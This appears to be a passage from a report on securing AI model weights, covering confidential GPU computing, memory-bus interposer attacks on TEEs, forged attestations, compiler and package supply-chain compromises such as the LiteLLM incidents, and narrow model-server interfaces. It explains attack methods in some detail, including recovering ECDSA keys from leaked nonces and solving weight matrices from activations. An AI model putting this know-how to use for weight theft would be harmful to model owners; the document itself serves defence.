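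According to Gu and colleagues, the confidential mode of NVIDIA's GPUs works only together with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. This virtual machine configures the GPU and holds the data before sending it to the GPU, so an attacker who takes over the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

A confidential virtual machine needs its own operating system. If the host and the guest both run ordinary Linux, a company that moves its model server into the virtual machine removes one kernel from the trusted base and adds another. By the earlier formula, the chance that the trusted code has no exploitable flaw hardly improves. The company benefits because it controls the guest's kernel. It can choose the kernel, strip it down, and avoid sharing it with other customers or giving the cloud provider's staff a login.

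The guest's kernel must still accept input from the host. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at a company that builds on TEEs, describes an attack called BadAML that uses this input. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables describing the available hardware. These tables can contain small programs, which the guest's kernel runs with access to all of the guest's memory, including the protected part. The security company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on an AMD server. One defence is to include the tables in the measurement so that the key service can detect changes, but the essay reports that Google's cloud did not publish signed reference values for comparison.

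NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, encrypts data and commands on the link between CPU and GPU, and a firewall blocks outside access to the protected part of the GPU's memory. When eight Hopper GPUs work together, the links between them carry unencrypted data, which NVIDIA accepted for speed. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts those links for up to eight GPUs. Eight of Blackwell's B200 chips have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, so a model with a trillion weights would fit at one byte per weight but not at two. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across a whole rack for the next generation, Vera Rubin.

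Sources disagree about whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says it does. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says that on both generations the weights are stored there unencrypted, protected by access controls, because encrypting them would slow every calculation. The second account is more likely to be right, because it is more recent and a detailed 2026 breakdown of what Blackwell encrypts includes only the links and the command channel. Reading the memory directly would require opening the chip's package, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

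The researchers also had trouble establishing how NVIDIA's system works, since most of it is closed. They had to intercept messages between components and compare them with patents. In a talk, NVIDIA said that one of the GPU's internal processors sets up confidential mode, but the patents describe a different one doing so, and the researchers couldn't tell which account was current. NVIDIA also fitted the protection around older components so that existing programs wouldn't have to change. As a result, data travels between the processor and the GPU by several routes, each with its own safeguards. Anderson's panel wanted a trusted base that could be examined, and outsiders can't examine most of NVIDIA's.

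NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* promises to keep weights from anyone with privileged access to the host, hypervisor, storage or network who acts "through normal platform control". The promise does not cover physical attacks, side channels (indirect clues, such as timing, that leak information), flaws in the inference software, or a compromised administrator of the key service. The inference software includes the Python libraries and the guest's kernel, so the customer still has to reduce that part of the trusted base.

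### Ascend-CC takes the processor out

In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) built a system for Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator that uses a single trusted execution environment (TEE). They trust only the accelerator and treat the host's processor, operating system and driver as hostile.

The model arrives encrypted, and the accelerator holds the keys. Normally the host can read and write parts of the accelerator's memory, so the accelerator removes the host's access before decrypting the model. It encrypts the results before making them available to the host.

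A model runs as a long list of tasks, such as multiplying two matrices or copying a result. Software on the host prepares that list, so a hostile host could still add a task that copies the weights out. Ascend-CC therefore checks the tasks and their programs against an approved version before the model runs.

This design removes the guest's operating system and the host-side driver from the trusted base, which neither a verified hypervisor nor a confidential virtual machine does. The accelerator's own code isn't tiny, though, because its firmware includes a minimal Linux kernel. Dhar and colleagues, several of whom worked for Huawei, could modify that firmware, but NVIDIA's customers can't modify the firmware on their accelerators. They tested a single accelerator with 32 gigabytes of memory, which is too small for a leading model. Extending the design to hundreds of linked accelerators would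 require each to verify the others.

### What confidential mode costs

Confidential mode slows a model mainly by adding work to communication, while the arithmetic runs at full speed. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs on the same B200 machine with the protection on and off. Sending one command to the GPU took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a simulated model that sent about 181 commands for each step of its answer, protection made each step 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the sequence once and replayed it with a single command, the step took only 4% longer.

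Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two small models on the older H100 in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Confidential computing reduced throughput by 15% and 17.5% relative to normal operation. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it calculates them relative to the slower, confidential run. Its percentages give the extra capacity needed to make up the loss, so a service that used 100 GPUs would need about 118 for the first model.

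| Job | Loss of speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Inference on one H100 | 15–17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Inference on one B200, unmodified software | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference on one to eight B200s, tuned software | about 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference on one Ascend 910A | 0.03–0.9% | Dhar and colleagues |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and have an interest in reporting low overhead, but they also published their less favorable results, and NVIDIA reports a similar figure of up to 98% of normal speed. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data. Neither study measured traffic between machines, which the largest models need and which Asad and Grunseid expect to be harder to protect efficiently.

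Engineers also lose some tools. NVIDIA's confidential mode disables detailed profiling of GPU programs because a profiler could leak protected data. This makes slow software harder to speed up, much as the SL5 draft's ban on interactive consoles makes debugging harder.

### Reading encrypted memory with cheap hardware

In 2025, three academic projects showed that someone who can open a server can defeat its memory encryption with inexpensive equipment. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

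| Attack | Equipment | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000, second-hand | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Extracted the key that signs attestations |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Gained access to protected memory by redirecting addresses |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000, second-hand | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Extracted attestation keys and passed NVIDIA's attestation without a TEE |

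WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the traffic between processor and memory. They work because the encryption is deterministic, so a program that writes the same value to the same address twice sends the same encrypted data to memory both times. An eavesdropper can't decrypt the data but can recognise repeats.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, explain how they turned this into a stolen key. To sign an attestation, Intel's software picks a secret one-time number k and processes it a few bits at a time. For each group of bits, it looks up an entry in a small table. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted form of every entry as the program filled the table, then watched which entries it read back. Each match revealed a few bits of k. In the signature scheme involved, ECDSA, anyone who knows k can calculate the permanent private key d from a single signature (r, s) on a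 message with hash h:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n

where n is a public constant. With this key they could sign a false attestation for any software they liked, and Intel's checks accepted it as coming from a fully updated machine. The essay on physical integrity puts the time needed at about 15 minutes, against under 45 for WireTap.

Forging the virtual machine's attestation also let Chuang and colleagues get around NVIDIA's attestation. The GPU signs its own report, but a key service relies on trusted software in the virtual machine to confirm that the GPU is attached to the same computer. They could therefore present a report from a GPU in a different computer and run the workload without protection.

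Battering RAM interferes with memory rather than only observing it. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address the processor does not protect. The same team used a similar technique in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with fixes. According to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on the work, the new attack bypasses the firmware defences by redirecting addresses while the machine is running.

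Both chip makers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and declined to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM. It recommended an integrity-checking mode on newer Xeon processors that helps against redirected addresses. When TEE.fail extended the listening attack to newer servers, Intel repeated in its statement *TEE.fail* (2025) that the attack was out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation.

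A microcode update cannot change the encryption circuit, so existing servers will stay vulnerable as long as they are in use. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) notes that Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption with every write. Intel discontinued that version, partly because it was slow, and Sakurai considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic.

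### Checking whose machine it is

For a company protecting weights, the extraction of attestation keys is the most worrying result, because a thief wouldn't have to enter the company's data centre. They could buy a server with the right processor, extract its attestation key at home and forge an attestation that the server is running the company's approved software. A key service that checks only that the chip is genuine and updated would then send them the key that decrypts the weights. The thief would also need a copy of the encrypted weights and a connection to the key service, but confidential computing is supposed to protect against attackers who have both.

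The remedy is to check which chip signed the attestation, as well as whether that chip is genuine. A company that owns its servers can keep a list of their processors' identifiers and reject attestations from any others. The forged attestation fails this test because the manufacturer's certificate ties the stolen key to the thief's own chip.

A company that rents servers needs its provider to vouch for them. Intel has proposed Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which the owner signs a certificate for each of its Intel processors. AMD lets registered cloud providers install a signing key that identifies them. Sakurai's TEE Anchor serves a similar purpose for Intel, AMD and Arm chips, and any organisation can issue the certificates. The check takes about five milliseconds. Sakurai works for a company with a confidential computing laboratory, but the idea is simple enough to assess independently.

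These checks confirm only who is responsible for the machine. Sakurai assumes that no attacker can physically reach the organisation's servers. This assumption puts the data centre's locks, guards and technicians back in the trusted base, even though confidential computing had removed the data centre's administrators from it.

### Attacks from the host's own software

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found a worse problem in AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Their attack requires only full control of the host's software and the ability to install old firmware, not an interposer. A TEE is meant to withstand an attacker with those powers.

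AMD designed its attestation keys so that a break-in through old firmware would not endanger newer versions. Each chip contains a secret root seed, and the seed for firmware version v comes from applying a one-way hash function H to it repeatedly:

seed(v) = H applied 255 − v times to the root seed

Newer versions use fewer hashes, so someone who steals an old version's seed would have to reverse the hash to get a newer one, which is infeasible. But anyone with the root seed can calculate the seed for every version.

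Shen and Qin first loaded old firmware with a flaw that AMD had mentioned in a 2021 bulletin without technical details, which let them run their own code on the chip's security processor. The chip stores its secrets in fuses, tiny switches that can change only once. AMD had blocked software from reading the sensitive fuses but had not properly blocked it from writing to them, and Shen and Qin used this to recover the root seed. They could then forge an attestation for any firmware version, including ones without the flaw.

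A list of approved chips would not stop this attack, because the attacker could extract the seed from a server on the list. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so a cautious company could refuse to release keys to that generation. AMD published its notice about the first flaw in May 2026.

Side channels are a slower way to get at protected data. AMD's *TDXRay*, a notice about other researchers' work, describes tools that let a malicious host track which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine uses. AMD's *SNPeek* describes a similar toolkit for AMD's own chips. AMD considers such leaks known and out of scope, and advises programmers to use algorithms whose timing does not depend on secret data. When a model's weights are all read in a fixed order, the memory access pattern reveals little about their values. The short decryption key is the better target, as it is for the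 timing channels on seL4.

### Whether these products defeat the operator

*Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, an essay by a builder of certificate systems, objects less to cloud TEEs themselves than to their marketing as a defence against the cloud operator. It concludes that a TEE can't provide that defence because the operator has physical access to every server. The essay recommends using cloud TEEs for narrow evidence, such as proof that a particular program handled a particular request, and keeping long-lived secrets in hardware that the operator doesn't own.

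The gap appears in the vendors' own material. NVIDIA promises secure operation "even in shared or cloud environments" on its product page, but its threat model excludes physical attacks. Asad and Grunseid's introduction, written about eight months after TEE.fail was disclosed, still lists someone with physical access among the people confidential computing keeps out. A buyer who read only the advertising would not have known that physical attacks were excluded, although Intel and AMD had said so in technical papers years before the attacks.

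How much this matters depends on the operator. According to the essay on physical integrity, Google, Amazon and Microsoft guard their data centres heavily, and fitting an interposer there would involve several people and leave traces. The essay treats quiet pressure on the provider as the greater concern. In 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. A provider under legal pressure could also change the firmware it supplies, though a demand for records probably could not compel it to do so. The essay also suggests that governments might obtain the chip makers' root keys, but labels this as speculation.

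The same essay quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer who worked on the company's confidential virtual machines. Glaze considers removing the host from the trust boundary a bad goal, and sees the real purpose as making "compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". On that view, a TEE is worthwhile if getting the data requires a conspiracy that involves hardware and leaves witnesses, rather than a quick command by one administrator.

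That is a reasonable standard for most customers but a low one for weights targeted by a top-priority state operation. RAND requires TEEs used at SL4 to resist physical attack, and current server processors do not. A company can partly compensate by running TEEs in its own guarded facility, where the SL5 draft's rule that at least two authorised people be present would make it hard to fit an interposer unnoticed. A TEE on a rented server in an ordinary data centre would still protect the weights from remote intruders and administrators, but it would lack the guarded facility's protection against physical attack.

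### What attestation needs from cryptography

All of these checks are reliable only if nobody can forge a signature without the private key. AMD's chips sign attestations with ECDSA, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break.

If someone could forge these signatures, they could obtain the key to the weights without touching a server or finding a flaw in its software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list quantum computers and advances in mathematics among the risks to confidential inference. They also warn that a thief can copy encrypted weights now and wait for a way to decrypt them, so replacing the encryption later doesn't protect copies already stolen.

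A company can change the algorithms in its own key service with a software update, but chips are harder to change. NVIDIA, for example, burns each GPU's identity key into the silicon during manufacture, and only the chip's security processor can use it. If the signature scheme behind such a key turned out to have a weakness, operators might have to replace the hardware before they could trust its attestations again.

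## Dependencies, compilers and firmware as part of the trusted base

A key service releases the weights' decryption key to any program whose hash is on its approved list. An attacker who can alter the program before the company approves it can therefore reach the weights without breaking a TEE, a hypervisor or a kernel. The trusted computing base includes everything that could make such a change, such as the program's libraries, the compiler that turns source code into a binary (the file a processor runs), the servers that run the compiler, and the systems that deliver updates. Much of this code never runs on the machine that holds the weights.

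### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the classic statement of the problem in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler for the language C is usually a C program itself, so programmers build each new version with the previous one. Thompson described how to hide a back door in that loop:

1. Change the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password.
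2. Add a second change so that, whenever it compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes again.
3. Compile this source once, install the resulting binary, and restore the original source.

Anyone who then compiles the clean compiler source gets another corrupted compiler, which will corrupt the login program. Neither program's source contains any trace of the attack.

A compromised compiler could tamper with the program that loads a model by adding instructions that hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers. Reviewers might read every line of a 1,000-line loader's source code without finding anything wrong. Ken Thompson warned in "Reflections on Trusting Trust" that such tampering gets harder to detect at lower levels of the system, and is almost impossible to detect in microcode, the instructions inside the processor itself.

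The seL4 team checked the compiled kernel against its C code, which is one way to guard against the compiler backdoor Thompson described. Few programs are small enough or well enough specified for this kind of check.

### Matching the binary to its source

Attestation shows which binary is running, but not whether that binary is safe or matches the source code people reviewed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party with something to lose audit the source. They add that an audit isn't enough, because whoever builds the program can add something to it, even if nobody has hacked the build server. If the cloud operator builds the program, the model's owner can't be sure the program won't leak the weights. Within a single company, an engineer who controls the build server could likewise add code the reviewers never see.

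Their preferred remedy appears to be a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same file every time from the same source. One party builds the program and publishes the binary. The others build it too, compare their results with the published file and discard their own copies. Ordinary builds often produce different files for harmless reasons, such as a timestamp in the file or a different order of processing, so engineers have to use fixed versions of all the tools and remove such variation at every step. For a program in a TEE, the steps are usually compiling the code, assembling the container image and packaging that image for the hardware.

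Separate builds, like layers of isolation, help only if they don't fail together. Two servers that use the same corrupted compiler will produce identical corrupted binaries, so comparing the binaries won't detect the attack Thompson described. David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) presents a method that compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is uncorrupted and its builds are reproducible, the final binary will exactly match the suspect compiler's own binary. To pass this check, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways.

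A company that lacks a reproducible build can use analysis tools to compare the binary with the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention BinDiff, which finds differences between compiled programs. This comparison takes skilled work and gives weaker assurance than a reproducible build, because a malicious change of one or two instructions may look like a harmless difference between compilers.

The company can also use a binary that a third party or an open-source project has built and vouched for. That party still has to show, through a reproducible build or binary analysis, that the binary matches its source code, and the company has to check that it did so. The company can't rely on the binary's popularity instead, because each user may assume that somebody else has checked.

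The build tools need similar care. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk that showed that a build process for Intel SGX programs downloaded its tools over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with enough access to the network could have replaced the tools.

### Signatures and firmware

After checking a binary, a company signs it so that machines can recognise the approved version. The signature shows that someone with access to the signing key approved those exact bytes. Keeping the key in an HSM prevents an attacker from copying it, but an attacker who controls the build system can still have the HSM sign a malicious file.

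A program's signature also stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the program, as the attack on AMD's Milan processors through old firmware showed. A company can take the old version off the key service's list, and can also have its machines enforce a minimum version number that can only go up.

Programs that were approved separately can still leak data when combined. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current accelerators cannot stop an attacker from chaining authorised operations to copy data out. For example, one approved program might move weights into a buffer, and another might send that buffer to the host. One defence is to check the whole list of tasks, as Ascend-CC does. Another is to merge the small accelerator programs into larger ones and verify that no combination of the larger programs can leak data. This needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software more complicated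 to write.

Firmware is harder to check than the model server because customers usually receive it only as a binary. They can't rebuild it without the source, so they have to analyse the binary or rely on the manufacturer and outside auditors. The SL5 draft calls for testing components, inspecting them for tampering and assessing suppliers continuously. These measures can catch a counterfeit part, but probably not a skilled change made and signed on the manufacturer's own build server. A company can reduce the number of these binaries by leaving out devices it doesn't need, and it can negotiate for source code before placing a large order.

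### Shrinking a model server's image

An inference server usually arrives as a container image that includes a small Linux system, a Python interpreter and many libraries. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty image, removing unnecessary dependencies and auditing the rest. The steps below illustrate how a company could apply that advice to a server that runs one type of model:

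1. Start with an empty image. A standard base image brings in a shell (a program for typing commands), a package manager and dozens of utilities, none of which the model uses.
2. List what the server has to do: check and decrypt the weights, accept a query, run the model and return an answer.
3. Add only the libraries for those jobs. They include the accelerator's runtime libraries, a cryptography library and the basic system library. Code for training, for downloading models and for other types of model stays out.
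4. Store the weights in a format that contains only numbers and their labels, such as safetensors. Python's older pickle format can run code when a program opens the file.
5. Compile the accelerator programs in advance. Some inference servers, including the widely used open-source vLLM, compile part of this code when they start. That puts a compiler inside the running service, and a measurement of the image does not cover the code it will generate.
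6. Record the hash of every remaining component, build the image on two separate systems, compare the results and sign the image.

Removing the shell and package manager leaves an intruder with fewer tools, although it does not fix any flaw in the server. The benefit is small if Python stays, because an intruder can use Python to do almost anything a shell can. A compiled server program would remove the interpreter as well, but it would require rewriting software that researchers change often. The accelerator's runtime libraries would remain in either case. They are large and mostly closed-source, so the number of packages may fall much further than the amount of trusted code.

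The number of packages still matters, because each one usually has its own maintainers, passwords and build system. Suppose, for illustration, that each package independently had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of publishing a malicious version. A server with 200 packages would have an 18% chance per year of depending on at least one such package, compared with 2% for a server with 20. Real compromises are not independent, since attackers use passwords stolen from one project to break into the next.

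### How attackers compromised LiteLLM twice

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that sends requests to many companies' models through one interface. Attackers put malware into its official releases twice in 2026.

*Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) traces the March attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the attackers first compromised through its automated workflow on GitHub, a site for hosting code. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without requiring a specific version, and the corrupted scanner exposed a password-like token for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers used the token to upload malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main download site for Python libraries. Trivy was not part of the LiteLLM package, so a list of the package's contents would not have included the compromised scanner.

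PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the malicious versions. That is about 780 a minute, compared with about 1,700 normally, so PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations took whatever version was newest. Dholakia and Jaff say in *Security Townhall Updates* that the packages were available for only about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure for the duration is more reliable because PyPI runs the site and published a timeline. The download count doesn't show how many victims there were, since automated systems can download the same package many times.

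The October attack went through LiteLLM's own release system. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that in May someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool. The company removed the file but did not cancel the key. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a token with full control over all of LiteLLM's code on GitHub. The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens, switched off the protections on the release system and pointed the system at a malicious copy of the code. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

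LiteLLM acknowledges that its system then "built, signed and published" the malware. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the release with the public source and found that an extra line in a configuration file copied in a folder missing from the public source. The malware ran whenever any Python program started on the computer, even one that never used LiteLLM. It sent passwords and keys to the attacker and checked every hour for new code to run.

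*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they gave access to. No organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach by late October, and the attacker seemed to want free use of models rather than their weights.

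The same malware could have led to the theft of model weights, however. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that on a cloud server it also requested the credentials the cloud provider issues to that server. If those credentials gave read access to the storage that held a model, the thief could have downloaded the files without accessing an inference server. Encrypted weights would have been useless to the thief if the key service released the key only to an approved TEE.

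### Which safeguards would have worked

A server that runs only one company's model doesn't need a gateway to other companies' models, so a minimal image would have excluded LiteLLM and avoided both attacks. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including Mistral's official Python library. LiteLLM was unaffected because it doesn't depend on that library and instead contacts Mistral's service directly, through the same general-purpose web library it uses for other providers.

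| Safeguard | Effect against the LiteLLM attacks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving LiteLLM out of the model server | Keeps the malware off that server in both cases | Credentials on other machines remain exposed |
| Accepting only files with known hashes | Works in both cases, unless the company updated during the attack | Known flaws stay until someone updates |
| Waiting three days before installing a release | Works in both cases | Delays urgent fixes and misses malware that stays hidden longer |
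| Checking the publisher's signature | Fails in October, because LiteLLM's own system signed the malware | Does not show what the file contains |
| Rebuilding from public source and comparing | Detects the October malware | Misses malicious code in the source itself |

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, fixed dependency versions did protect users of the official container image from the March attack. A version number is weaker protection than a hash, though, because a publisher can sometimes add a new file under an old number. In July 2026 PyPI stopped accepting new files for releases more than 14 days old, the programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog. PyPI knew of no attack that had used this route. Container labels can change too, and in October labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to malicious images for a time.

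After March, LiteLLM adopted a PyPI system that replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones. This makes a stolen token much less useful, but it doesn't stop an attacker who controls the system that requests the tokens, as the October attacker did. In November LiteLLM also stopped storing a signing key for its releases, but this change has the same limitation.

### Reviewing code without delaying urgent fixes

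A company that freezes its software for review also keeps any flaws in it until the next update. PyPI recommends a waiting period for new releases, but warns that urgent security fixes should not have to wait. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default. An attacker who controls a project could try to exploit that exception by presenting malware as an urgent fix.

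Pressure to release quickly can weaken review, as it did before the October attack. LiteLLM normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. That week it had let any two engineers start and approve a release, so that it could publish updates and fixes more often. Wang points out that the attacker had enough power to remove the approval requirement anyway. Relaxing it probably made the attack harder to notice, but the attack would have been possible without that change.

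Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw and exploit it before users install the fix. LiteLLM (2026) says that AI agents can use a public fix to work out an attack immediately, so it has set up a private channel that gives organisations fixes for the most severe flaws before it publishes them. Early access helps a company that can install a fix within hours. But fewer outsiders can inspect a private release, any recipient could leak it, and the company has to trust another update system.

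A small image eases the conflict because it needs fewer updates. If each package had two security fixes a year, a company would have to review 400 fixes a year for an image with 200 packages, but only 40 for an image with 20. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend a general loader that works with many models, so that the company can introduce a new model as an encrypted file without changing the program or reviewing it again.

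When a serious flaw appears in the trusted software, the company can take the model offline until it has reviewed and signed the fix. Users lose service for a few hours, but the weights stay safe. If only certain malformed queries can trigger the flaw, the gateway may be able to block them in the meantime. If the gateway is outside the trusted base for the weights, engineers can update it immediately with much less risk.

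## Designing the few operations that may touch the weights

A model server built entirely from reviewed and signed code can still leak the weights if it offers callers the wrong operation, such as RAND's function that returns one weight at a time. After deciding which code to trust, a company still has to decide exactly what that code will do on request.

### What makes an interface narrow

To let a researcher ask a model a question, a company could give her a shell on the model server, mount the folder that holds the weights on her own machine so she can run the model there, or offer a single call that takes text and returns the model's answer. She gets her answer in each case, but with the shell or the folder, anyone who steals her password can also copy the weights. At one gigabyte per second, reading two terabytes from the folder takes about 33 minutes, and the requests look the same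 as those for loading the model for legitimate use.

Restricting access to the weights file doesn't make a shell safe, because a general-purpose computer has many other routes to the same data. *Tessera* (2026) gives an example from NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles. Without exploiting any flaw, the researchers recovered all the weights of three small models by reading /dev/mem, a special file that lets a privileged program read the machine's memory.

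A narrow interface for weights follows five rules:

- It has few operations, so that people can examine each one and the ways callers might combine them.
- Inputs have a fixed size or a format that a short program can check completely.
- No operation runs commands or code that the caller supplies.
- No operation returns the weights, even in pieces.
- On every call, the server checks who is calling and what they may do, and records the call.

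*Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues), a chapter of Google's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, recommends small interfaces of this sort for all important systems. It defines a system's interface as every way to query or change its internal state, including administrators' tools. By that definition, a model server with a single "generate text" call still has a very wide interface if it also has a remote login for maintenance.

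Barrett and colleagues' main example is a program that sends new settings files to web servers. Such a program commonly logs in to each server, writes the file and restarts the service. It only needs to write the file and restart the service, but the login also lets it stop the server permanently, start a different program or read any data the account can reach. The alternative is to tie the login key to one short script that receives a file, checks it and restarts the service. They rate the ordinary login as poor for auditing and enforcing least privilege, and the script as good for both. They warn that the script approach becomes hard to manage with many different actions, but a weight server needs only a few.

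An attacker who takes over the sending program can still send a harmful file through the script. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that a separate system sign each file, so that the attacker would have to compromise both.

Small operations also make logs more useful. An auditor can tell what happened from an entry that records a file's hash and the name of the person who sent it, but not from one that records only that someone opened a shell. A knowledgeable insider can also easily get around tools that record typed commands.

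### An example specification

The table below sketches an example interface, not a published standard, for a server that runs one finished model. It assumes the weights arrive encrypted and that user accounts and the tokenizer stay on a gateway outside the trusted base.

| Operation | Accepts | Returns | Refuses | Who may call it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load model | The number of an encrypted model file | "Loaded" or an error number | Unsigned files, old versions and formats that can contain code | Two release managers together |
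| Run inference | Up to 100,000 token numbers and a maximum answer length | Up to 10,000 token numbers | Longer queries, unknown tokens, and requests for probabilities or internal values | The gateway |
| Report health | Nothing | A fixed record of temperature, memory use, software version and last error number | Any input, including requests for logs or memory contents | The monitoring system and operators on duty |
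| Rotate key | A new public master key, signed by the company's offline root key | The weights' key, encrypted under the new master key | Master keys without that signature | Two key custodians together |
| Erase | The number of the loaded model | Confirmation | Requests to delete the encrypted master copy | Any one operator on duty |

A query can have a very simple format. Each message could start with two four-byte numbers, the token count n and the maximum answer length, followed by n four-byte token numbers. The server then checks that n is at most 100,000, that the maximum answer length is at most 10,000, that the message is exactly 8 + 4n bytes long, and that every token number exists in the model's vocabulary. These checks cover every possible message and take a few dozen lines of code. Images need more work, but the gateway can first decode them into a grid of fixed size, so that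 the image decoder and any flaws in it stay off the server that holds the weights.

Military networks use a similar checking program, called a guard, between systems with different levels of secrecy. In *vCDS*, Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues object that outsiders can't verify existing guards because their specifications and test results are secret, and they propose a design that runs on the verified kernel seL4. A company could also run its query-checking program on seL4, and that program is small enough to verify too.

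The number of people each operation requires should depend on the harm it could do. Whoever controls the new master key can decrypt the weights, so key rotation takes two people. Erasing takes only one, because the encrypted master copy survives and a mistake interrupts service for a few hours, whereas waiting for a second person during an intrusion could give the attacker time to steal the weights.

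Five operations and five roles make 25 combinations, of which the table allows six. A test can try all 25 and confirm that the other 19 fail, whereas nobody could write such a complete test for a shell. Barrett and colleagues recommend tests like this, which check that each role can do its job and nothing more.

The specification has no operation for updating the software. To change the software, engineers start a server from a new signed image, and the key service releases the weights' key only if it has approved that image. An attacker who takes over the gateway can still ask the model unlimited questions, and the answers reveal something about the weights, so the company also has to limit the information that leaves in the answers.

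### A file that is also a program

The best-known format that the load operation has to refuse is Python's pickle. A pickle file is a series of instructions for a small interpreter inside Python. Most of the instructions build numbers, lists and tables, but others look up a function by name in the installed libraries and call it with values from the file.

Programmers use this feature to save and rebuild complicated objects. An attacker can use it to call the function that runs operating-system commands, and the command runs while the file is still loading. An operation that appears only to load a model can therefore run any command with the server's privileges, which makes its interface as wide as a shell's.

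Checking a file's signature before opening it does not help if the file already contained a malicious instruction when it was signed, perhaps because someone saved the model on a compromised computer. A loader can also restrict pickle to a list of permitted functions, but someone then has to check that no combination of those functions can do harm.

The safetensors format needs no interpreter. A file begins with an eight-byte number giving the header's length. The header lists each block of weights by name, number type, shape and position, and everything after it is raw numbers. The loader only has to check that the blocks fit inside the file and match the listed shapes. The company should also check a model's configuration files, since some loaders run Python code that a configuration file points to.

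### What researchers ask for

Five operations are enough to serve a finished model, but researchers need more. Interpretability researchers want activations, the intermediate values that a model computes at each layer. Much of a layer's work consists of multiplying a vector of activations x by a matrix of weights W to get a new vector y:

y = Wx

Someone who can see both x and y for enough different inputs can solve for W. If the vectors have d entries, d independent pairs are enough. With the inputs as the columns of a matrix X and the outputs as the columns of Y,

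W = YX⁻¹

For vectors with 10,000 entries, an attacker needs 10,000 pairs of input and output vectors to recover the matrix. Each token in a query supplies one pair, and a query in the example specification can contain 100,000 tokens. One call that returned the activations on both sides of the matrix could therefore reveal all 100 million of its weights, apart from rounding errors.

A narrower operation would run an approved analysis inside the server and return one score, such as how strongly the activations point in a certain direction. But if callers can choose any direction, they can request each of the activation vector's 10,000 entries in turn and rebuild it. The approved program therefore has to fix the directions in advance, so researchers must already know what they are looking for.

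Fine-tuning widens the interface in other ways. The server has to accept large datasets, and the training code becomes part of the trusted computing base. Callers can now change the weights, so an attacker with a stolen account could sabotage the model. The tuned model can stay on the server, where researchers use it through the inference operation. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that modifies their effect. Researchers may want to download the adapter, but it is safer to keep it on the server too, because training computes it from the protected weights. Fine-tuning also changes what the inference operation returns, so anyone who judged inference safe on its own has to reconsider it.

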